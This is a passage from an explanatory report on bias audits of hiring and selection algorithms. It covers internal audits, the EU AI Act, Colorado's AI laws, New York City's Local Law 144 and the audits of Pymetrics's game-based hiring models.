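There is little public evidence that companies follow all five stages. Most of the auditors in the 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues had built their own methods and tools. The nine practitioners Malone-Gawu interviewed, who were not discussing this procedure, described their companies' fairness frameworks as fragmented and unevenly applied, with individual teams or companies defining fairness for themselves. But nobody seems to have shown that the full procedure finds more discrimination than a simpler check would.

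### What happened at Twitter

Twitter's audit of its photo-cropping software is better documented, although the software chose between faces in a picture rather than between applicants. From 2018, a model decided which part of a large photo to show in the preview. Staff had tested it for racial and sex bias before launch and found none. In September 2020, users began posting examples in which it showed a white face and cropped out a Black one.

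Twitter's machine-learning ethics team then repeatedly paired portraits of two people and recorded which face the cropping model picked. The company published the results in May 2021. The model departed from an even split by 8% in favour of women over men, and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The racial difference was 7% among women and 2% among men. Twitter stopped cropping ordinary photos in its phone apps so that users could decide how to frame them.

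This is a good example of an internal audit leading to a change, but the company's first test had missed the problem, and it ran the second only after public complaints. The team also depended on the company's goodwill. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off most of the team.

### Why insiders may miss a problem

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that their work can turn into reputation management. A bad audit result can delay a launch that their colleagues' bonuses depend on.

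A developer that controls the test can also get a good result by choosing the data. Suppose a tool passes 50% of one group and 37.5% of another in the long run, an impact ratio of 0.75. In a test on 200 people from each group, the tool has about a 29% chance of scoring above 0.8 by luck. A developer that runs five such tests and reports only the best can report a pass about four times out of five.

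This can happen without dishonesty. Engineers are more likely to look for mistakes in a test their product has failed than in one it has passed. Or the test data may be unlike the real applicants, as may have happened at Pymetrics.

Developers have similar freedom in choosing the measure. They can pool results across all their customers' jobs, or report equal selection rates and leave out unequal error rates. Companies could limit both problems by writing down the data, the measure and the pass mark before anyone runs the test.

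Raji and colleagues rely on a fixed procedure. They cite international surveys of tax audits, which found that an established method was one of the best ways to get companies to respect the results. This gives reason to expect engineers to accept an audit's findings, but it doesn't show that the findings are right.

### When a test becomes evidence

A company that tests its software creates documents, and in a US lawsuit the other side can usually demand the relevant ones. An internal report of an impact ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant with the first step of a disparate impact claim. If the engineers also recorded an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, the applicant could use it as the less discriminatory alternative needed for the third step. A company that knew about a disparity and did nothing may also look worse in court than one that never checked.

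Fixing a disparity can also create legal risk. If the Office of Legal Counsel is right that choosing a model to narrow a racial gap is intentional discrimination, notes explaining the choice could support a disparate treatment claim. The design history file that Raji and colleagues recommend would contain both kinds of evidence.

Lawyers often respond by putting the audit under attorney–client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if their purpose is legal advice. The company asks a law firm to assess its legal risk, and the firm hires a statistician, who reports to the firm. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit they expect.

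These protections have limits. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. A rejected applicant who sues can still seek the hiring records and ask another expert to calculate the impact ratio.

Privilege also discourages publication. A company that shows an audit report to its customers or the public generally loses privilege over it, and may have to hand over related documents too. The same can happen if the company uses the audit to defend itself in court. Companies therefore have a good reason to publish only flattering audits, so published audits are likely to give too favourable a picture. Lawyers may also limit who inside the company sees the findings, which makes it harder for the engineers to act on them.

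Congress has tried to reduce this deterrent for lenders. Since 1996, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act have protected the results of a lender's "self-test" if the lender acts to correct any likely violation it finds. But the protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending fictitious customers to a branch. It doesn't cover analysis of the lender's existing loan files, which would be the most direct way to find disparate impact. Title VII gives employers no equivalent protection.

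Researchers cannot easily tell how much testing these risks prevent, because a company that decides not to test leaves them nothing to count.

### Why neither company can finish the audit alone

Suppose a developer with no conflict of interest tests its software on 100 people from each of two groups and recommends that employers interview everyone who scores at least 60.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
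|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 60 or more | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.92 |
| Score of 80 or more | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |

The developer reports a ratio of 0.92. An employer with few vacancies interviews only people who score 80 or more and gets a ratio of 0.5 from the same model. The developer could publish results for many possible cut-offs, but it still wouldn't know who will apply to each employer.

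The employer also has the records needed for a validity study, which show whether high scorers turned out to be better workers. But it usually has no way to find out why the gap exists or to train a model with a smaller one.

To complete an audit, the developer would have to tell the employer which version of the system is in use, how that version works and what alternatives exist. The employer would have to tell the developer its cut-off, its selection rates by group and how the people it hired performed. Each would be giving the other information that could be used against it if an applicant sued them both.

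### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets most developers ("providers") check their own high-risk systems. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Under *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems in seven of these areas go through "internal control", without a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. The seven areas include employment, education, law enforcement, and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits.

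The eighth area is biometrics, which includes software that claims to recognise emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these systems can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, but they lose that choice if they haven't fully applied recognised standards. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often involve an outside assessor.

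Internal control has three parts, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The provider:

- verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
- examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies;
- verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it plans to monitor it, match that documentation.

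These steps don't require the people checking the system to be separate from the people who built it, so a provider could complete the whole procedure without conducting an audit as Birhane and colleagues define it. Hartmann and colleagues classify this kind of assessment as having no independence and cite the legal scholar Lilian Edwards's argument that it provides too little oversight.

There is a practical case for the EU's choice. Outside checks of every résumé screener and credit model would require many more approved assessors, and member states have been late in setting up even the present system. A provider's self-assessment also isn't final, since national authorities can ask for its documentation, and the bodies that enforce equality law can ask through them.

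The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also look for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. But the Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups, so a provider can choose the test as well as judge whether its own system passes.

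*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes it easier to get the data for such a test. Providers could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, and the amendment lets deployers do the same under the same conditions. The organisation must show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it after correcting the bias. However, the amendment explicitly does not require deployers to look for bias.

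Another condition bars any other party from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. On a plain reading, an employer that collects applicants' ethnicity for this purpose can't give the individual records to the developer. The two could probably still exchange totals for each group, but the developer couldn't use those to trace the cause of a gap.

The duties on providers have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 in the eight listed areas, which include employment and credit assessment according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

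Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers the type of system, not each copy, so a developer could release a résumé screener in November 2027 and keep selling it to new employers for years without assessing it under the Act, as long as the design stayed essentially the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

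### Colorado's change of course

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, was more demanding than most US states' laws. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with annual impact assessments. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the start date moved from February to 30 June 2026 and that, after a legal challenge in federal court, the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce the law that summer.

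The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay that date.

The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. It replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with duties to share information:

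- Developers must tell deployers what the system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and what its known limitations and risks are. They must also report significant updates.
- Deployers must tell people that they use the system. If the outcome is unfavourable, they have 30 days to explain the system's role and how to ask for more information.
- The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data, and can request a review by someone with the power to change the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable".
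- Both must keep records for at least three years that show they have complied.

The law does not require developers or deployers to test for discrimination. The legislature's staff summary (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*) lists notices, corrections, human review and liability, but not testing. The requirement to disclose "known" risks could discourage testing, because a developer that has never measured a racial gap has no known gap to disclose.

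Insurers are a partial exception. A separate Colorado statute, still in force, forbids them to discriminate unfairly through algorithms and predictive models, and requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules making them check for it. For everyone else, the main legal reason to test is the risk of losing a discrimination case. The new law leaves existing anti-discrimination law in place, confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under that existing law, and provides that complying with the new duties is no defence.

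A rejected applicant in Mobley's position could use the law to find out the name, version and developer of the software that scored him, but not how it treated other applicants.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and in most cases he must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. For the financial year in which the law takes effect, the legislature gave the attorney general's department an extra $46,190, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time job.

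## Do commissioned outside audits work?

An outside auditor did not build the system and has no bonus that depends on its launch. But the company being audited usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies the data. The best evidence of how well such audits work comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has since 2023 required outside bias audits of some hiring software and made employers publish the results. Companies can keep most other commissioned audits private.

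### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

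The audit can be a short calculation of selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor doesn't have to examine how the tool works, test whether it predicts job performance, or consider age or disability.

The law applies to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city and to fully remote jobs attached to a city office, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. It protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees being considered for promotion. The law therefore doesn't require an audit when an employer uses software to search a database of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply.

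Employers, not vendors, are responsible for making sure an audit takes place. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be based there. A vendor can still commission an audit and let its customers rely on it, so either the employer or the vendor may pay.

An auditor counts as independent only if it did not help develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The audit fee presumably doesn't count as such an interest, since otherwise no auditor paid by an employer would qualify. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

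Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. The city's rules include a worked example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of the Asian women do, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though a rejected applicant can still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

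The penalties apply to using a tool without an audit or without the required notices. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test in three cases: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

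An employer that ranks applicants by giving 40% of the weight to a software score and 30% each to experience and education needs an audit, because the score has the most weight. If it weights all three equally, it probably doesn't need one, even though the same software may still determine who gets an interview. Groves and colleagues point out that two employers using the same model from the same vendor can therefore reach different conclusions about whether they need an audit. The rules also exclude formulas whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

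Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. An employer that decides its tool is exempt doesn't have to register that decision or explain it to anyone.

Few audits appeared under New York City's AI audit law. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, then had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues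 call this situation "null compliance".

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The difference is large enough to suggest that the law reaches few of the tools that people might expect it to cover. It doesn't measure lawbreaking, because some of that software only stores applications and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

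Employers' discretion may also make the tools look fairer in published results than they are. An employer that sees a poor result can give the tool's score less weight, decide that the law no longer applies, and publish nothing. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Most tools may treat groups roughly equally, or employers with worse figures may have kept them private.

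### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports, which 31 organisations had posted. Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half. The city keeps no central collection, and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

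In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Of the individual sets of comparisons, such as all the racial groups for one tool, 23% had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of these low-ratio sets, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

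Impact ratios below 0.8 can arise by chance, so the 53% figure does not mean that about half of the tools discriminate. A full audit compares 14 combinations of race and sex, and some of those groups are tiny. Suppose every applicant has a 50% chance of passing, regardless of group. In a group of 17 people, there is about a one in six chance that six or fewer will pass, which puts the group's impact ratio below 0.8 if another group passes at exactly 50%. With 14 groups, an auditor should often find at least one low ratio by luck. The city doesn't require a significance test, which would help readers judge whether a low ratio is due to chance.

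Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In another of the city's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit it. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. The rule has a statistical reason, but in practice it often removed the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. A developer's tool could disadvantage these applicants for years without any single audit having enough data to show it.

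Many reports also lacked basic information. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date when the employer started using the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires employers to publish it. They couldn't identify the job in 62%, though the law doesn't require employers to disclose it. Some reported selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Most of these cases came from the way DCI combined data before choosing the comparison group.

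### Data from other employers, or from nobody

An auditor can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution and don't require the employers to be hiring for similar jobs.

Suppose an employer contributes 50 applicants from each of two groups to a pool that contains 5,000 from each. The table shows what the employer could report on its website.

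| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This employer's applicants | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.5 |
| Other employers' applicants | 2,475 of 4,950 | 2,376 of 4,950 | 0.96 |
| Published result | 2,495 of 5,000 | 2,386 of 5,000 | 0.96 |

When an audit pools data, the employer's own applicants have almost no effect on the published ratio. Pooling can also hide disparities in particular positions, as it did at Pymetrics. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained.

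They also found results that appear more than once without explanation, which they call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include some of the same underlying analyses. An applicant comparing two of these employers might think both had similar records on discrimination, when the figures came from the same pool of data. All the duplicates were in DCI's audits. The researchers couldn't establish the cause of each one, and pooling would be a lawful explanation.

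About 16% of the reports used no records of real applicants. The rules allow "test data" if there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department lets the auditor define that term and sets no standards for the test data. At least one audit gave fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator. In a large sample, random scores give impact ratios close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

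The rules can reward employers for collecting less demographic information. An employer that doesn't ask applicants for their race or sex has no usable records, so the department's guide directs it to use test data instead, while an employer that carefully collects the information has to use it.

### How missing data could change the results

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without. The auditor has to report how many such applicants there are but leaves them out of the selection rates and impact ratios.

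Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference these people could make. Suppose a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* pass, and there are another *x* applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate must then be in this range:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

At both ends of the range, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected them all at the lower end and passed them all at the upper end.

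Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 applicants known to be women, and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown. If all of those 100 are women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 25% (50/200) to 75% (150/200). If the men's rate is 60%, the auditor will publish an impact ratio of 0.83 for women, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.42, or women could have the higher selection rate.

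When the researchers did this for the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants belonged to the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures allow for the worst possible results among the unknown applicants. They show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on the auditor having left those applicants out, but they don't estimate how many tools fail the four-fifths rule.

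Auditors could narrow the range with little effort. The tool has already scored the unknown applicants, so the employer should know how many passed. If 40 of the 100 passed, women's selection rate must be between 31% (if all 60 who failed were women and the others were men) and 64% (if all 40 who passed were women and the others were men). Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing results for unknown applicants, which the law doesn't require.

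Auditors could also have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, but the department forbids inferred data. The ban avoids the errors in such estimates, but an audit that leaves out most applicants can be even less accurate. Readers would learn more from seeing both sets of figures with their likely errors.

### What the auditors said

The auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues had serious difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The way the law divides responsibility probably made this worse. An employer may have to rely on its vendor for records of the tool's scores, but the law doesn't require the vendor to provide them, and it gives the auditor no right to demand them.

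Many auditors also had to interpret the law for the clients they audited, helping employers work out whether a tool fell within the law's definition and how to apply the rules to it. An auditor paid to decide whether a tool is covered has a reason to say it is, because the employer then needs an audit, but may also want to please a client who would prefer that it weren't.

Nine of the 17 interviewees called the four-fifths rule a flawed target but said they had to address it to satisfy clients. This is some evidence that publication puts pressure on employers, since the rule's 0.8 threshold isn't in the law. Publication also gives employers a reason to look for data or methods that put them above the threshold. Some auditors worried that the law left enough room for interpretation to let companies choose favourable data.

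These interviews don't show how common such behaviour is. Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations, and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part. Auditors also have an interest in blaming poor audits on clients and legislators.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period (Hoodline, 2026).

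The department had relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but an applicant could easily fail to get one through. The Comptroller's staff posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one case, the person who answered told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

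Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant may know only if the employer has disclosed it. This makes it hardest to complain about employers that ignore the law completely.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Both writers work for DCI, one of the main auditors under the law, so their firm has an interest in how strictly the city enforces it.

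The 17 are only potential violations, and one company could account for several. But disagreements over minor details are unlikely to explain the difference. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit, so neither could show how many employers should have published one and didn't.

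The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But with so few complaints and such narrow checks, it would have had little evidence even if non-compliance were common. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations fully.

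### What changed in 2026

The department became more ambitious under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. By April, Gibson Dunn was advising companies to reassess their compliance with the laws the department enforces, in *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In the autumn, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

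The department also gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, which could help with its earlier lack of technical expertise. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, advises them to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. But the department has many other responsibilities, and its recent initiatives also cover hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

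A bill introduced in the City Council in May would create an office to oversee AI, with an online complaint form and the power to recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithms and automated hiring tools affect employees. Both measures make stronger enforcement more likely, but no fine under Local Law 144 had been widely reported by late November 2026.

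### What the law achieved

Wright and colleagues note that Local Law 144 was the first law to require published bias audits of commercial software. Its drafters had no earlier system to copy, and some of its faults became clear only because researchers could check what companies had to publish.

Employers have good legal reasons to keep a low impact ratio private, but more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found included at least one below 0.8. Without the law, the public would probably have seen few of these figures. Well-known employers such as Morgan Stanley and Pfizer have posted audits, and anyone can now ask them about the results.

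There is much less evidence that applicants have benefited. The theory behind the law, as Groves and colleagues describe it, is that openness would help applicants make better-informed choices and lead companies to improve their tools to protect their reputations. But an applicant who needs a job may not be able to refuse a tool, and can't learn much about an employer from results pooled across employers. Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024 but couldn't tell whether the tools had improved, because the reports often lacked version numbers and some of the later ones used data from the same period as the earlier ones.

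Other legislators have copied the law's notice requirements more readily than its audit requirements. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 and requires employers to tell people about automated hiring tools, but not to audit them. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that Connecticut's courts may still consider an employer's testing for bias when they hear a discrimination claim. This gives employers there a reason to commission audits, although they don't have to publish unfavorable results.

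### Is the problem outside auditing or this law?

Most of the faults would remain whoever did the audits. Even an independent auditor can't report on an employer that decides it is exempt, and one who did only the required calculations would still pool data from unrelated jobs and use the median as the cutoff for every scoring tool. If the result was poor, the employer could keep using the tool unchanged.

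Legislators could change these rules without changing who does the auditing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before using a tool, and that the city publish all the audits in one place. They want auditors to explain how they combined their data, measure disparities at the cut-offs employers use, and calculate how much missing information could affect the results. They also want audits to cover more protected characteristics, including age and disability, but they doubt that all their recommendations together would be enough.

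The rules allowed a meaningless audit, but the auditor who chose to produce it and the client who chose to accept it still bear some of the responsibility. The department describes its requirements as a minimum and allows auditors to add explanation. Some auditors identified the job even though the rules didn't require it. Others could have published the range of possible results, warned readers that most applicants were missing, or refused to use random scores.

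Auditors who depend on clients for work have a reason to make these choices. A client that only needs a valid audit gains nothing from a longer report with less certain results, and can hire another auditor next year. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which that auditor said a tool had failed. A client that received a failing report might have stopped using the tool and had nothing to publish, so this doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient.

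New York's experience is therefore strong evidence against this law's design but weaker evidence against commissioned auditing in general. Legislators could test commissioned auditing more directly by giving the same employer's records to two auditors, one chosen by the employer and one not. If the auditors chosen by employers regularly wrote the more favourable reports, better rules for calculating impact ratios would not be enough.

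## What do independent researchers and journalists add?

Three groups have examined Pymetrics's models, which recommend or reject job applicants based on how they play online games. The company's own researchers and a university team it paid found no breach of the four-fifths rule, while independent academics found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions. This is close to a direct comparison of rival auditors, but no one seems to have given two of them the same employer's records.

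### The company's figures and the audit it paid for

Pymetrics's own researchers produced the study of 60 hiring models that Webster cites, which found an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so if they followed a bell curve, about one in ten would have been below 0.8.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the audit that Pymetrics funded. Four computer scientists at Northeastern University carried it out in the summer of 2020, to check whether the company's software enforced the four-fifths rule as promised. Pymetrics said it built each model as follows:

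1. It trained the model to tell 50 to 100 of the client's high-performing employees apart from a sample of other people who had played the games.
2. It ran the model on a separate reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had given their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group.
3. If any group's pass rate was less than four-fifths of the highest, a data scientist adjusted the model and tried again. If no version passed, the company abandoned the model.

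The auditors read the code behind seven completed models and had the full data for one. They also fed the software misleading data about a company's employees, as a dishonest client might. The software either produced a model that passed the test or halted the process. However, the auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer to prevent this, which the auditors considered reasonable.

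The team took precautions against influence from its client, Pymetrics, and published the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*. According to that page, Pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the auditors would run. The company paid the university before seeing the findings, and the auditors could publish bad ones after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that the company had "passed this audit", subject to stated limits. They removed one section from the public version at Pymetrics's request because it described proprietary methods.

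Those limits probably mattered more than the fee. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test groups defined by a combination of traits, such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they said was beyond their abilities as computer scientists. They also left out the company's checks on real applicants, and warned that the reference group might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job.

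In 2025, Kun was still citing the audit as an example of good accountability. The company had opened its code to outsiders and answered their requests for information, which few of its competitors had done. But even an honest and careful auditor can miss the most important question if the contract doesn't cover it.

### Four years of real applicants

The records that Bommasani and colleagues obtained cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. When the researchers pooled all the applications, as the company had done, Black applicants' impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold.

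They then tested each position separately, using only applicants who had reported their race. A gap counted as adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and was statistically significant.

| Group | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
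| Asian | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction for multiple tests removed 54 of the 136 positions with apparent adverse impact against Black applicants, and about four of the remaining 82 should be false alarms. The last column of the table uses the corrected figures. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can choose to investigate a single employer.

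About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants, who were far more numerous, is 29,320.

Adverse impact by sex alone was rare, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. But 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The paid auditors had agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex.

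The results also varied by occupation. After correction, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, but only 2 of 64 in sales. Pooling the rates had hidden these differences, just as it can make opposite gaps in warehouse and finance jobs cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told HR Dive that the result surprised her because the company had earlier published combined figures showing no measurable bias.

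### How all three results can be true

| | Pymetrics's researchers | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examined | 60 models in use | The code of seven models, with full data for one | Models' recommendations for 1,746 positions |
| Whose results they used | Real candidates | A reference group of past players | Real applicants |
| How they judged disparities | Average across jobs | Each model before release | Each position after release |
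| Main result | Average Black–white impact ratio of 0.93 | The software enforced a ratio of at least 0.8 | Adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions |

The company's result and the independent one differ mainly because an average can be good even when the results for some jobs are poor. The choice of comparison group also matters. The company compared Black candidates with white candidates, whereas Bommasani and colleagues compared them with whichever group did best in each position, which can only lower the ratio.

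The paid auditors' result differs because they tested the models on a reference group instead of the employer's applicants. Suppose a model passes 50% of one group and 45% of another in the reference group, a ratio of 0.9. The employer then advertises the job to the first group through a professional association and to the second through a general jobs website. If the association's members play the games more like the current staff, the model might pass 60% of them and 45% of the others, lowering the ratio to 0.75 even though the code still works as the auditors confirmed.

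The pass mark an employer chooses could also affect whether a model meets the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics tested its models at two pass marks, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. Wilson and colleagues tried others on the one model they had full data for, and it met the rule only up to about the 80th percentile. It would have failed for an employer that interviewed only the top tenth of candidates.

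Pymetrics told the auditors that it guarded against this kind of problem by retesting models on real applicants after release and replacing any that failed. The data cover four years, so some of the 82 positions may have used models that the company later replaced. But the scale of the disparities suggests that the retesting missed problems or was slow to correct them. Neither group of academics examined the retesting, so it is hard to say which.

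In the independent study, about 60% of applicants gave no race, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too few known Black applicants to test. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the positions with adverse impact and the people affected. Those totals are probably too low, but the 10.6% rate could be too high or too low because the positions they could test may not be typical.

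The data also end in 2022, and another company bought Pymetrics that August, so the data may not describe the product employers use now. The researchers did not test whether the games predict job performance, or whether Pymetrics could have built equally good models with smaller gaps. An employer might therefore have a legal defence for some of the 82 positions. Because the models score games, the findings may not apply to software that reads résumés.

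### Rejected by everyone

Because many employers used the same vendor, Bommasani and colleagues could follow one person's applications to several companies. They wanted to know whether a person rejected by one model was more likely to be rejected by the others.

If each decision were independent, the chance of rejection from every position would be the individual rejection rates multiplied together:

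P(rejected everywhere) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Pymetrics's models rejected about 42% of applicants on average. If the decisions were independent, four typical positions would all reject the same person about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), but 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four. The researchers also calculated the expected rate using each position's actual selection rate. They found that more people were rejected from every position than independence would predict, however many applications they had made.

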